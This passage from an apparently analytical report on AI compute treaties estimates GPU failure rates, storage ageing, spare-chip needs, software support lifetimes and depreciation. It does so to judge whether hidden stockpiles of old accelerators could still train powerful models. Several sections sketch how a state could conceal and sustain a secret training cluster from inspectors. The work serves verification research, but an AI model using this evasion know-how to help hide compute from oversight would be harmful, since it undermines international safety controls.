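A discount could also change what a state hides. Baker and colleagues point out that a party planning to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught, so a system of checks is about as strong as its weakest part. If a treaty gave A100s a weight of zero, a state could declare all its H100s, pass every inspection and build a secret cluster from A100s. Any discount would therefore have to be safe even if states planned around it.

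### What the view assumes

The argument holds only if old chips keep working. None of these authors offers failure records showing that they do, and Scher and colleagues' remark about a lifecycle of a few years could be evidence that they don't. The number of chips that must survive depends on the compute limit.

The surviving chips must also be able to work together. Scher and Thiergart cite two kinds of evidence that training can be spread out: Google trained its Gemini models across several data centres, and smaller academic experiments used distant machines that exchanged data less often. But Google had its own very fast network and a large supply of matching chips, while a state might have chips of several generations, worn or missing network equipment, and links it was trying to conceal. The examples make distributed training plausible for such a state, but they do not show how much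 efficiency it would lose.

The deepest disagreement is over whether AI becomes dangerous at a fixed level of ability or only at the frontier. Scher and colleagues argue that an AI that could destroy humanity is equally unacceptable whether or not others have better ones, so a stock of old chips that could train one must stay in the count. Scher and Thiergart recognise that watching whoever has the most compute may be enough if an agreement concerns only the most capable models of the day.

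Baker and colleagues lean towards using verification to oversee models near the frontier, so that society can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. They think it is probably not viable to hold everyone below a fixed level of compute or ability indefinitely, because chips and algorithms keep improving. Their rules would apply to projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, and the definition of "high-end" would change as chips improved.

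Old chips would eventually drop out of the count under that approach, but not quickly. If the threshold were the combined speed of 2,000 of the best chips available, a stockpile of 100,000 H100s would stay above it until a new chip was 50 times as fast as an H100. Excluding the stockpile would be safe only if defences against the models it could train were ready by then.

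## How often accelerators fail in use

Both sides of the argument over old chips depend on the share of accelerators that break each year, but neither side offered failure records. Most existing records come from supercomputer centres and AI companies that wanted to keep their own machines running, and their engineers use "failure" for anything from a crashed program to a dead circuit board.

### How a chip wears out

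An accelerator has no moving parts, but current and heat slowly change its materials. Inside the chip, the stream of electrons in a thin metal wire pushes metal atoms along with it. After years of this, a gap can open in the wire, or enough metal can pile up to touch the next one. Engineers call the process electromigration and usually estimate the time to failure with Black's equation:

time to failure ∝ j^(−n) × e^(E/kT)

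Here j is the current per unit of the wire's cross-sectional area, T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant, and n and E are constants that engineers measure for each type of wire. The wire's lifetime depends strongly on temperature because T is in the exponent. If E is 0.9 electronvolts, a typical value for copper, a wire at 80°C lasts less than half as long as the same wire at 70°C.

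Transistors also age. A transistor switches when the voltage on its control electrode, the gate, passes a threshold. Over the years, voltage and heat trap charge in the thin insulating layer beside the gate, which shifts the threshold and slows the transistor. Designers allow for some slowing, but once ageing exceeds that allowance, the chip starts to make errors at its normal clock speed. It may still work at a lower speed. A cloud company might scrap such a chip, but a state that could not replace it would probably accept the lower speed.

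A chip and the board beneath it expand by different amounts as they warm up, so every cycle of heating and cooling flexes the solder joints between them, and eventually some crack. Steady use is therefore easier on solder than frequent switching on and off, as Jon Peddie, who runs a firm that studies the graphics industry, says in Network World's *Do data center CPUs have shorter lifespans?* A secret site that shut down whenever inspectors came near would strain its solder more than one that ran continuously.

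Memory cells can also go bad. Error-correcting codes repair a single wrong bit. If two bits in the same small block are wrong (a double-bit error), the hardware can detect the error but not correct it. An A100 or H100 then swaps the faulty row of cells for a spare row. When the spares run out, the GPU may need a reset or a reboot, and operators replace GPUs that keep reporting the problem (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, 2025).

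All this usually takes years, but a factory defect can kill a chip in its first weeks. Engineers therefore expect the failure rate of a large batch to follow a "bathtub" curve. The rate starts high while defective units fail, drops to a low and fairly steady level, then climbs as the surviving units wear out.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran Titan, a supercomputer with 18,688 Nvidia K20X GPUs, from 2012 to 2019. The machine had trouble both early and late in its life. Before the laboratory had certified it, solder began to crack in the roughly 20,000 connectors that joined the GPUs to ordinary processors. Jeff Nichols, who oversaw computing at the laboratory, said the connectors had too much gold, which was reacting with the solder, according to Oak Ridge Today. Hruska reported in *Solder Problems Trip Up Titan Supercomputer, Delay Final Certification* that Nichols refused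 to accept a stability rate of 92% and that the manufacturer, Cray, had to repair the damaged cabinets.

Public figures for Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation are scarce. *GPU Useful Life*, a set of online research notes, credits the chip analyst Dylan Patel with an estimate that 15% of deployed Blackwell GPUs have to go back to the manufacturer. It describes these as early failures that testing can screen out. If the figure is right, a state that hid unused Blackwell chips could lose 15% of them soon after switching them on, with no warranty replacements. A state that took chips from a running data centre would lose far fewer, because the previous owner would already have replaced the defective ones. In either case, the loss would occur once rather than every year.

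### Interrupted jobs and dead chips

A large training run divides one calculation among thousands of GPUs that must stay synchronized, so a fault in one GPU can stop them all. Engineers then restart the run from its last saved copy, often using the same GPU after resetting it. Counting these interruptions as permanent failures therefore makes accelerators seem much more fragile than they are.

Meta's engineers recorded 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days while training the language model Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s, as Shilov reports in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*. That is about one every three hours. GPU faults, including failures of the links between GPUs, caused 148 of them, and memory faults caused another 72. Shilov puts the annual failure rate at this pace at around 9%, which is what the two counts together give:

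220 faults × (365 ÷ 54) ÷ 16,384 GPUs ≈ 9% a year

The count of 148 GPU faults may be wrong. Shilov gives it as 30.1% of the 419 interruptions, but 148 is 35%, and 30.1% would be 126. With 126 faults, the rate would be about 8%.

A bigger problem is that the calculation treats every fault as a dead chip, although a reset clears many link and memory errors. A GPU that died during the run would almost always have stopped the run, and so would be among the 220. So 9% is close to the maximum rate at which Meta could have permanently lost GPUs in those 54 days. The figure doesn't cover a chip's fourth or fifth year, and Shilov thinks GPUs probably fail more often after their first year.

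Cui and colleagues studied a more varied set of machines for longer. Delta, a cluster at the University of Illinois, had 448 A100s, 400 A40s (a less powerful model of the same generation) and 320 H100s. The researchers searched 855 days of its system logs, from January 2022 to May 2024, for serious GPU errors. They found that an error in NVLink, the connection between GPUs in the same server, occurred somewhere in the cluster every 6.9 hours on average. Such an error does not necessarily destroy a GPU or even stop the job running on it. About a third of the jobs that encountered one finished normally, because the hardware detected the damaged message and sent it again.

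The least reliable part was a small processor on the GPU that takes over control tasks from the server's main processor. More than 99% of its errors put the GPU out of action until someone rebooted the server. In one case, it took 23 hours to clear the server of jobs and bring it back, but the GPU worked again afterwards.

Memory was over 30 times as reliable as the rest of the GPU hardware on Delta, but it caused a third of the GPU-related interruptions in Meta's run. Different definitions may explain part of the gap. Delta's reliability results also come mainly from its A40s and A100s, so they may not apply to the H100.

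On average, each GPU server in Delta was available 99.5% of the time, with about seven minutes of downtime a day. Cui and colleagues simulated larger systems with the same reliability and found that an operator would need 5% to 20% more GPUs than a job uses to keep it running. A state with 100,000 chips and no other spares could then use only about 83,000 to 95,000 at once. Most of this reduction would apply from the first day, and the reserve chips could later replace dead ones. If availability rose to 99.9%, the operator would need only a quarter as many extra GPUs.

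Delta's GPUs were also used less heavily than those in a long training run. The A100s were busy about 51% of the time and the H100s, which had only recently arrived, about 20%. *GPU Useful Life* cites a Meta study of 24,000 A100s that ran at more than 80% utilisation for 11 months. According to the notes, individual GPUs rarely failed, although a fleet of that size had failures every day. One permanent failure a day among 24,000 GPUs would be 1.5% a year.

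### Seven years of Titan

*GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analyses records of more than 100,000 years of combined GPU service, covering most of Titan's life. It also describes three rounds of repairs, two to the mechanical assembly around the GPUs and one to the circuit boards.

Titan's GPU failures rose sharply after the first few years. Its operators had projected about one failure a day, but in the early years they saw one a week, or about 0.3% of the GPUs a year. The rate began to climb in July 2015, according to Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*. At the peak, Titan was losing 12 servers a day, each with one GPU. That is 84 times the early rate, and would have affected 23% of the machine if it had continued for a full year. Some of those servers may have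 returned to work after a reboot, but many of the GPUs had to be removed.

By late 2016, engineers had traced the trouble to a manufacturing fault on the card, not in the GPU chip itself. Resistors on the card were failing, according to *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023). A GPU with a bad resistor would either produce double-bit memory errors or lose its connection to the server's main processor. Healthy GPUs also have occasional double-bit errors, so operators waited until a GPU had several before removing it. In the meantime, one bad card could ruin several jobs.

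The staff could not easily repair the cards, and Nvidia no longer made the K20X, but by July 2017 they had found or commissioned enough replacements for 9,500 of the 18,688 GPUs. A state with a hidden stock could face the same problem without Nvidia's help.

Min and colleagues counted 19,319 GPUs in the older batch, which the laboratory had installed before 2016. Of these, 3,093 failed with double-bit memory errors and 1,127 by losing their connection, a total of 4,220, or 22%. The lost connections were concentrated around three and a half years of service, as was one of the two clusters of memory errors. Very few GPUs in the newer batch failed. Min and colleagues left that batch out of their model, partly because the two batches failed for different reasons and combining them would have been misleading.

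The 4,220 failures in 100,000 years of service amount to a rate of about 4% a year. The replacement cards account for perhaps 20,000 of those years but few of the failures, so the rate for the older batch alone is about 5%.

These rates understate how unreliable the older cards were. Nvidia used a model based on each card's age, location and exposure to heat to choose which ones to replace, and at the peak the model predicted specific failures with more than 90% accuracy. The laboratory therefore removed many cards shortly before they would have failed, and those cards don't appear in the records as failures. Adding all 9,500 replaced cards to the 4,220 failures gives an extreme upper limit, though it counts some cards twice. The result is about 14% a year over all 100,000 years of service, or 17% if we leave out the replacement cards' years.

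Heat strongly affected which cards failed first. Titan's cooling units were at the bottom of its cabinets, so the GPUs at the top ran hotter (Clark, Min and colleagues, *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions*, 2025). *SSH-Net* (2026), which analysed the same records, found that GPUs in the top third of a cabinet were less likely to survive than those in the bottom third for both kinds of failure. A secret programme might therefore have to choose between cooling equipment that could reveal the site and hotter chips that fail sooner. It could also run its chips below full power and accept slower training.

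To limit the damage from the old cards that remained, Titan's operators changed the scheduling software so that the largest jobs were more likely to get new cards, while small jobs and those that did not need a GPU went to servers with old ones. Zimmer and colleagues illustrate the problem with simplified failure rates of one a day among the 9,500 new cards and five a day among the 9,188 old ones. At those rates, a job on 4,000 new cards would run for an average of 57 hours between failures, compared with 11 hours on 4,000 old ones. In simulation, the new scheduling gave large jobs a third more hours on reliable GPUs. A secret programme could do the same by training its main model on its best chips and running small experiments on the rest.

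Those simplified rates come to about 4% a year for the new cards and 20% for the old ones. They probably include failures that a reboot fixed. At one permanent failure a day, the new cards would have had several hundred failures before Titan closed, but Min and colleagues found only a few.

### The 30% loss rate in GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could affect the economy, uses a much higher rate. It assumes that the world's stock of AI computing power shrinks by 30% a year unless companies buy more. The main text attributes this to both hardware failure and obsolescence, but the appendix derives the number from Titan's failures alone. According to the appendix, Titan's GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, and the failure rate is one divided by that time. That would be 36% a year, which Epoch AI gives as roughly 30%.

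One divided by the average life gives the failure rate only if the average includes every GPU and the rate is constant. Most of Titan's GPUs did not fail while they were being monitored, so their full lifetimes are unknown, and the average of 2.8 years probably covers only those that did fail. If a laboratory runs 100 GPUs for six years, and 20 fail at an average age of 2.8 years while the other 80 keep working, there are 20 failures in 536 GPU-years of service, a rate of 3.7% a year.

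The failure totals confirm that the rate is too high. At 30% a year, 100,000 years of service would have produced about 30,000 failures, roughly one for every GPU Titan ever had. Min and colleagues count 4,220 in the older batch and only a few in the newer one. The appendix also says that GPUs installed in 2017 often lasted more than three years, which cannot have happened on Titan because the laboratory shut it down in the summer of 2019.

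The Titan records don't support a failure rate of 30% a year, though 30% may still be a fair guess at how much commercial value accelerators lose each year. A verifier who used it as a failure rate would wrongly assume that more than three-quarters of a hidden stock had failed after five years.

### The claim that GPUs last one to three years

Many people who say that data-centre GPUs last one to three years are repeating one anonymous remark. An investor who posts on X as Tech Fund published a message from someone described as a "GenAI principal architect" at Alphabet, and Shilov covered it for Tom's Hardware in 2024. The architect reportedly said that GPUs in use 60% to 70% of the time usually survive for one to two years, and three at most. Shilov could not confirm the architect's identity and warned readers not to trust the claim completely, but found it plausible because modern GPUs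 draw 700 watts or more.

Network World's account of the same message contains a much milder claim, that GPUs at that level of use would last three years instead of an expected five, and that lighter use would restore the five. A Google spokesperson told the magazine that the remarks were inaccurate and that the company's experience with Nvidia GPUs was "consistent with industry standards". Google gave no failure rate, so we can't infer from its denial how long its GPUs last. Network World concluded that the claim was speculation.

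The engineer and blogger Sean Goedecke doubts the architect's estimate for another reason. In his experience, senior engineers often make rough estimates on little evidence, and he thinks an architect who knew how often Google's GPUs failed would probably have given the rate.

If GPUs failed at a constant rate and lasted three years on average, about 790 of the 16,384 H100s in Meta's 54-day run should have died. If they lasted two years on average, about 1,170 should have died. Meta had at most 220 such faults, including those that a reset fixed. This result doesn't rule out a sudden wave of failures in the third year, which would have to be checked with data from older hardware.

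The evidence that accelerators can run for many years is mostly anecdotal. Goedecke notes that Google says it has eight-year-old TPUs running in production at "100% utilization". The chief executive of Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud company, claimed in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. Nvidia began making A100s in 2020. Summit, Titan's successor at Oak Ridge, had 27,648 V100 GPUs and stayed in service from 2018 until late 2024.

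None of these examples gives a failure rate. Google did not say how many TPUs of that age had already failed, and a server can stay in service for years while technicians replace its GPUs. But if accelerators normally failed within three years of heavy use, companies would have few machines of this age unless they had replaced most of the chips. Most of Titan's older GPUs also lasted more than three years, despite a known defect. A life of one to three years might be accurate for a bad batch or badly cooled chips, but it is not a reasonable assumption for a whole stock.

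### Survival after five years and beyond

To turn a failure rate into a number of surviving chips, the simplest method is to assume that the rate stays the same at every age. If λ is the failure rate per year, the share still working after t years is:

S(t) = e^(−λt)

The table applies this to the running example of 100,000 hidden H100s. The last column shows how long the stock would take to fall below 80,000 chips, roughly the number needed to reach a limit of 10^27 FLOP in a year.

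| Rate per year | Basis for the rate | Working after 5 years | Working after 10 years | Years until fewer than 80,000 work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | Slightly above Titan's early rate | 98% | 96% | 56 |
| 4% | Titan's average over its whole life | 82% | 67% | 5.6 |
| 9% | Meta's run, with every GPU fault treated as a dead chip | 64% | 41% | 2.5 |
| 20% | Titan's remaining old cards after the replacements | 37% | 14% | 1.1 |
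| 30% | GATE | 22% | 5% | 0.7 |

The evidence supports a permanent failure rate of between less than 1% and 9% a year for the first five years. A reasonable single estimate is 4%, which would leave about 82,000 of the 100,000 chips after five years. That estimate includes the effects of a serious manufacturing defect, so a sound batch could do better. But an H100 draws far more power than a K20X did, and poor cooling at a secret site could make it fail sooner. For GPUs to "mostly" break after about five years, as the *AI 2040* reader suggests, λ would have to be about 14% or more (a loss of 13% of the surviving chips each year), which is above Meta's ceiling for fairly new H100s.

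A cautious verifier would use a loss rate near the bottom of the range, because overestimating losses is riskier than underestimating them. If it assumes a loss of 9% a year and the true loss is 1%, it will estimate that 64,000 chips still work when 95,000 do. Under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, it might then wrongly conclude that the stock could no longer break the limit within a year. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the choice of rate hardly matters, because about 80 chips would be enough to break it in that time.

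The assumption of a constant failure rate is the weakest part of the calculation. At Titan's early rate of 0.3% a year, more than 98% of its GPUs would still work after five years. If the rate instead stayed at 0.3% for three years and then jumped to 20%, only 66% would still work after five years, and 24% after ten.

A failure rate that rises gradually can mislead just as badly. Reliability engineers often use the Weibull distribution, in which the share surviving to age t is e^(−(t/η)^k) and η sets the length of life. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and rises with age if k is greater than 1. Two batches of chips, one with k equal to 1 and the other with k equal to 3, could both have 82% still working after five years. Inspectors who only counted survivors in year five could not tell them apart. By year ten, 67% of the first batch would still work, but only 20% of the second.

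For this reason, the formula becomes much less reliable after about year six. Titan's records end before the machine was seven years old, and by then half of its cards were replacements. The oldest A100s are about six years old in late 2026, and the oldest H100s about four. Google has TPUs that have lasted eight years, but they do not show how fast the failure rate rises. The stock could also lose many chips at once, because cards from the same production run share the same weak parts. A verifier could not count on this, since the next such defect might affect a different generation from the one a state had hidden.

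Companies could answer much of this from records they probably already keep. The most useful would be a history of every A100 in a large fleet, with its installation date, hours of use, temperature and the reason it left service. Without the reason, a working chip removed to make room for a newer one would look like a failure. The records would also need to show whether a replaced GPU had failed permanently or worked again when tested, and whether the fault was in the chip, its memory or the board. Ostrouchov and colleagues have published the service history of Titan's GPUs along with their analysis code, so others could use the same format. Nvidia's warranty returns would help with the early years, but only records from fleets still in use past year six can show when wear becomes the main cause of failure. Chips stored switched off age differently and would need separate tests.

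## Storage, repair and software support over many years

Nearly all the failure records come from data centres where the chips were in regular use and technicians could order parts and install new drivers. A state with a hidden stock might leave half of it in a warehouse for five years, then have to start and maintain those chips without help from Nvidia.

### What ages when the power is off

Some of the wear inside a chip stops when the power is off. Electromigration needs a current, and the charge that slows transistors builds up under voltage. Solder joints also no longer flex as training runs heat and cool them, although an unheated warehouse still warms and cools with the seasons. *Datecode Selectivity & Shelf Life of Hermetic Packages*, written by Biddle for the chipmaker Texas Instruments, states that nothing inside an unpowered chip degrades it in normal storage if the package is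 hermetic (airtight). AI accelerators don't come in airtight packages, so damp air can get in.

Microsemi, which makes programmable chips, says moisture is the main limit on the shelf life of chips in plastic packages. Moisture corrodes metal contacts and collects inside the plastic. If a technician solders a damp part, the heat turns the water to steam, which can crack the package. ZVEI, the German electronics manufacturers' association, calls this the popcorn effect in its *Guidelines for the Long-Term Storage of Components, Subassemblies and Devices* (2014). A GPU already on its board faces this risk only if someone repairs the board, and baking the part dry first reduces it.

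Keeping chips dry is cheap compared with buying them. Madsen (2008), in *Component Reliability After Long Term Storage*, found that a standard sealed bag with a drying agent keeps moisture low enough for 32 months, and a bag designed for long storage for more than five years. Microsemi repacks its stored chips every two years. A state could do the same or dehumidify the whole warehouse.

Some ageing continues even in dry air. Where two metals meet in a solder joint, their atoms slowly mix and form a compound that can weaken the joint. Tin can also grow hair-like crystals called whiskers, which reach up to several millimetres and sometimes cause short circuits. SAE International's *GEIASTD0003A Long Term Storage of Electronic Devices* (2017), an industry standard, does not cover either problem because both occur whatever the storage conditions, though temperature affects their speed. The trade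 publication I-Connect007 reports that the compounds grow twice as fast for every 10°C of warming. It recommends storage at 12°C as a compromise, because cold encourages whiskers. At 12°C, the compounds would grow a quarter as fast as at 32°C.

The equipment around the chip ages too. Server power supplies contain aluminium electrolytic capacitors, which hold charge across a thin oxide layer that the liquid inside can damage during storage. ZVEI says that such a capacitor may leak a relatively large current when first powered after storage, but that the leakage falls after several hours, so technicians can test old power supplies before connecting them to expensive GPUs. Batteries have a maximum shelf life that careful storage can't extend, but the small ones in servers are easy to replace. Grease in fan bearings can thicken, rubber seals in pumps can harden, and old coolant can corrode pipes.

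### What the storage studies can say about an H100

The longest storage tests used much simpler chips. In *Long Term Storage Evaluation of Semiconductor Devices*, Smith, Lange and colleagues examined 56 batches of Texas Instruments parts that had spent 10 to 21 years in controlled warehouses. They test-soldered 483 parts with no failures and found no sign that storage had made the parts less reliable.

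Some manufacturers promise much less. Aiman, replying to a customer on Intel's support forum, gave a shelf life of 36 months and said Intel offered no assurance for 15 years. That is the limit of what Intel will guarantee, and its chips may last longer. The US military once required buyers to retest chips more than three years old, but dropped the rule in 1995.

None of the parts that Smith and colleagues tested had more than 104 contacts, and many had fewer than ten. An H100 has five stacks of memory chips beside its processor, each with 1,024 data connections to the processor, for a total of 5,120. The 483 test parts had about 9,600 contacts between them, fewer than the memory connections in two H100s.

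With no failures among 9,600 contacts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 3,200 (the upper limit at 95% confidence). At that rate, an average H100 would have one or two bad memory connections. The chip has some spare connections, but several faults could make it lose part of its memory or stop working. The comparison is crude because Smith and colleagues mainly tested whether unused parts could still be soldered, and a stored H100 is already soldered. Madsen's study left out solder bumps, the tiny balls of metal that join chips inside a package like the H100's.

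The silicon itself is probably not the weak point. *On the longevity and inherent hermeticity of silicon-ICs* (2025) tested 34 chips for medical implants, under voltage and for up to a year, and found that the chips' own layers could keep moisture and salts away from the circuits. Large packages have more joints and more layers that can separate, so the good results for simple parts apply more to an H100's processor than to its connections to memory.

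The standards and studies cited here do not give the survival figures for stored accelerators that a verifier would need. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Electronic components* (2017) describes the technical risks of storage as fairly low but does not guarantee that stored parts will work. SAE International extended its guidance to complete electronic assemblies, which are closer to a GPU on its board, in *GEIASTD0003B Long-Term Storage (LTS) of Electronic Devices* (2025).

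Engineers could test the effects of storage directly by taking A100s and H100s that have passed a full check and keeping some in dry bags, some in an ordinary warehouse and some in servers left switched off. Every year, they would take a fresh sample from each group and run it at full load for several weeks, because a joint that weakened in storage might fail only after the chip had heated and cooled many times. They would compare the results with those for similar chips that had never been stored. If none of 300 chips stored the same way failed, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of chips stored that way would fail.

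Finding out how well chips survive storage would take five years, but cloud companies may already have some of the data. They keep spare GPUs, and their repair records could show how often a spare failed when installed and how long it had been stored. Until someone publishes such figures, a cautious verifier should assume that a state can store its chips for years with few losses.

### Servers, switches and cables

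A working chip can't train a large model by itself. H100s usually sit in servers of eight, so a cluster of 10,000 GPUs needs 1,250 servers, each with its own processors, memory, power supplies and fans. Each GPU usually has its own connection to the network. With 64-port switches, a network that lets all the GPUs exchange data at full speed needs about 780 switches and 30,000 cables. The site also needs transformers, pumps and chillers.

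One broken part can therefore leave several working chips unusable. If 2% of the servers failed, 200 working GPUs would be out of use until technicians repaired the servers or moved the GPUs. Some links between GPUs also depend on software. In large Nvidia servers, switch chips called NVSwitches connect the GPUs, and a program called Fabric Manager has to set up the switches. If Fabric Manager isn't running, programs can't start on the GPUs, according to Nvidia's *CUDA Toolkit 13.0*.

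Most of this equipment is easier to replace than the GPUs. Ordinary data centres use the same kinds of fans, power supplies and cables, and an agreement on AI chips would probably leave them on sale. The circuit boards that hold eight H100s and their NVSwitches are harder to find, so a state would want spares or would have to take them from other servers.

How hard a GPU is to repair depends on where the fault is. A skilled technician can replace a bad resistor or power component on a board, though Titan's staff found even that difficult with thousands of cards. Replacing a faulty memory stack is much harder because the manufacturer bonds it into the same package as the processor. A state would probably remove a GPU with that fault and use it for parts.

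### How many spare chips a cluster needs

Suppose a state wants to keep 10,000 GPUs running for six years and can't buy any more. If 1% fail permanently each year and technicians replace each one at once, the average number of spares it needs is:

10,000 chips × 0.01 failures per year × 6 years = 600 spares

At 9% a year, the highest rate consistent with Meta's records for fairly new H100s, the same calculation gives 5,400. The number of failures will vary a little by chance, so a careful planner would keep slightly more. The table also includes a 4% rate, which is the single estimate that the failure records support.

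| Annual failure rate | Average spares needed | Spares for 99% confidence | Chips working after six years with no spares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | about 660 | about 9,400 |
| 4% | 2,400 | about 2,510 | about 7,900 |
| 9% | 5,400 | about 5,570 | about 5,800 |

The calculation assumes that the failure rate stays constant and that every spare works when it comes off the shelf. If 15% of unused spares were defective, as in the estimate for Blackwell GPUs, the state would need about 710 spares at the 1% failure rate. If the failure rate were 1% for three years and then 9% for three, the state would need about 3,000. These figures exclude the separate reserve the cluster needs to cover for chips that are only waiting for a reboot.

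The state could also use some of its existing chips as spares. With the 100,000 hidden H100s in the running example, it could keep a cluster of about 94,000 chips at full size for six years if 1% fail each year, or a cluster of about 65,000 if 9% do.

But a state would get more computing from its chips by running them all from the start than by keeping some as spares. At a 9% annual failure rate, a state with 15,400 GPUs could run 10,000 and hold 5,400 in reserve, for 60,000 GPU-years of work. If it ran all 15,400 and let the cluster shrink, it would get about 71,000. At 1%, the gain is only 3%. Running all the chips takes more servers and makes the site easier to find, so a state might still prefer to keep some switched off. In either case, a verifier who discovered a cluster of 10,000 GPUs could not assume that they were the whole stock.

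### When cloud companies retire old GPUs

Microsoft and Google rent out GPUs through their cloud services and publish the dates when they stop offering old models. The table covers three generations of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs.

| GPU | Launch | Microsoft's retirement date | Google's retirement date |
|---|---|---|---|
| K80 | 2014 | August 2023 | May 2024 |
| P100 | 2016 | August or September 2023 | September 2026 |
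| V100 | 2017 | September 2025, or up to June 2026 in some regions | None announced by September 2026 |

Microsoft's general migration guide gives 31 August 2023 as the retirement date for the P100, but another Microsoft page is titled *Migrate your NCv2 series virtual machines by September 6, 2023*. Microsoft set a general retirement date of 30 September 2025 for its V100 service, NCv3, and later gave several regions extensions. Google Cloud customers lost access to the P100 after 15 September 2026, according to *NVIDIA P100 end of support*. Google Cloud does not list the V100 among its retirements, although it will retire the T4, a smaller and slightly newer GPU, in August 2027.

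Ornn Compute's *On GPU Depreciation* quotes an estimate that the GPUs Microsoft retired in 2023 had a useful life of seven to nine years, counted from each model's launch. The oldest Microsoft service using these GPUs began in 2016, so even its first GPUs had served customers for only about seven years, and those installed later for less. Google's P100s lasted about ten years by the same measure. These dates show that companies can keep a service running that long, but not how many of the original GPUs still worked at the end.

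Microsoft said that newer GPUs did the same work faster, usually at a lower total cost, and were easier to support. Google Cloud linked its decision on the K80 to Nvidia's June 2022 announcement that it would end support for the model. The companies did not say that the GPUs had worn out, but a state that kept unsupported models running would have to manage without Nvidia's software updates.

### What the end of software support prevents

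Programmers use CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, to run calculations on its GPUs. The CUDA toolkit turns their code into instructions for a particular generation of GPU, and a separate program, the driver, operates the hardware. Nvidia's *CUDA Toolkit Release Notes* (2025) date version 13.0 of the toolkit to 7 August 2025. That version dropped support for the Volta generation, which includes the V100, and for the two generations before it.

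Programmers can't use the new CUDA toolkit to build programs for the V100, but they can still use version 12.9, and programs they have already built will run as before, according to Nvidia's *Navigating GPU Architecture Support*. The last driver series for the V100, number 580, reaches its end of life in June 2028, according to Nvidia's *Supported Drivers and CUDA Toolkit Versions*. Nvidia will then stop fixing bugs and security flaws in those drivers, but installed copies can keep running.

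The loss also affects software that depends on Nvidia's. Most AI researchers write their training programs with PyTorch, a free software library that uses cuDNN, Nvidia's collection of fast routines for neural networks. When newer versions of cuDNN dropped Volta, PyTorch's developers had to choose between updating cuDNN and keeping Volta in their builds for CUDA 12.8. They dropped Volta from those builds, as they explain in *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11*.

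According to PyTorch's *Notice* (2026), version 2.14 is the last that owners of the V100, an old GPU, can download ready to use. To run a later version, they must compile it themselves with a CUDA 12 toolkit. PyTorch's developers still test that this works and have asked V100 users to report problems. A state with competent engineers could manage the extra work, at least until the developers stop testing.

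A V100 cluster with copies of CUDA 12.9, driver 580 and PyTorch 2.14 could train any model in 2035 that it can train today. Its owner could also use many new training methods, because researchers usually publish them as mathematics or ordinary PyTorch code. If a method needs fast routines written for newer GPUs, engineers would have to rewrite those routines for the V100, and some would run slowly because the V100 lacks the newest low-precision number formats.

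Security fixes matter less at a secret site with no internet connection. Replacement servers could cause more trouble, since a new machine might need an operating system that the old driver doesn't support. The state could avoid this by storing spare servers and copies of the operating system along with the GPUs.

A state could keep one set of software for nearly every Nvidia data-centre GPU sold before an agreement that began in 2026, so it would not necessarily have to run each generation separately. CUDA 12.9 can build programs for GPUs from before Volta up to Blackwell, and Nvidia lists both the V100 and the Blackwell B200 as supported by a later version of driver 580. Chips from later generations would need newer software.

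The A100 and H100 make up a much larger part of the potential hidden stock, and both still have full support. Nvidia's toolkit supported Volta for about eight years after its launch. If Nvidia supports later generations for as long, toolkit support would end around 2028 for the A100 and 2030 for the H100, and the last drivers would get fixes for about three more years. Nvidia has not announced these dates. A state that had saved the software could keep using the chips for training after support ended, so a verifier should not set a chip's weight to zero at that point.

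## What depreciation schedules and rental prices show

Companies usually retire working GPUs because newer ones would earn more, so a verifier might be able to use company accounts and rental prices to judge when old chips stop being useful. Investors have argued over this evidence since late 2025 because billions of dollars of reported profit depend on how long AI chips last.

### How a company spreads the cost of a chip

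Suppose a company pays $40,000 for an H100 and its share of the server, network and storage, the price that Zeoli (2026) uses in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* The company does not record the whole sum as an expense in the year it pays. It chooses an accounting life, the number of years it expects to use the chip, and spreads the cost over those years. Large cloud companies generally use straight-line depreciation, which charges the same amount every year:

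annual charge = (price − expected resale value) ÷ accounting life

If a company spreads the cost of a $40,000 chip evenly over six years and assumes no resale value, it charges $6,667 a year. The chip's value in the accounts (its book value) falls to $20,000 after three years and to zero after six. If the company chose a life of three years instead, it would charge $13,333 a year and report lower profits at first, although the chip would cost the same and do the same work.

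A different accounting life does not always change the annual charge. A company that plans to sell the chip for $20,000 after three years would spread the other $20,000 of its cost over those years, which again comes to $6,667 a year. Under accounting rules, equipment's life is how long the company itself expects to use it, so two companies can honestly choose different lives for the same chip, as Cooper (2026) argues in *Hyperscaler depreciation*.

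Book value is also a poor guide to a chip's physical age or condition. According to National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025), depreciation starts only when equipment enters service, so a GPU waiting in an unfinished data centre is not yet depreciating. A chip with a book value of zero may still be running. Amazon (2026) includes fully depreciated equipment in its reported property totals.

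### The lives companies use

The table gives the accounting lives that five large owners of AI chips apply to their servers.

| Company | Accounting life of servers | Latest change to server lives |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Five to six years | Cut from six to five years for some equipment in January 2025 |
| Alphabet | Six years | Raised from four years in 2023 |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | Raised from four to six years in July 2022 |
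| Meta | 5.5 years for most servers | Raised from five years in January 2025 |
| CoreWeave | Six years | Adopted in 2023 |

Amazon raised the useful life of its servers from five to six years, then shortened it for some of them only a year later. In the *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* of its annual report, it attributed the cut to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI, and put the extra depreciation in 2025 at $1.4 billion. According to Cooper, it also recorded about $920 million in charges for equipment it had decided to retire early.

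Meta lengthened its servers' useful life to 5.5 years at the same time. The change cut depreciation by $2.92 billion in 2025 and raised net income by $2.59 billion, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*. The companies may differ because Meta does not rent computing power to outsiders, so it has no customers asking for the newest chips. But Amazon still uses six years for much of its equipment, which is longer than Meta's 5.5.

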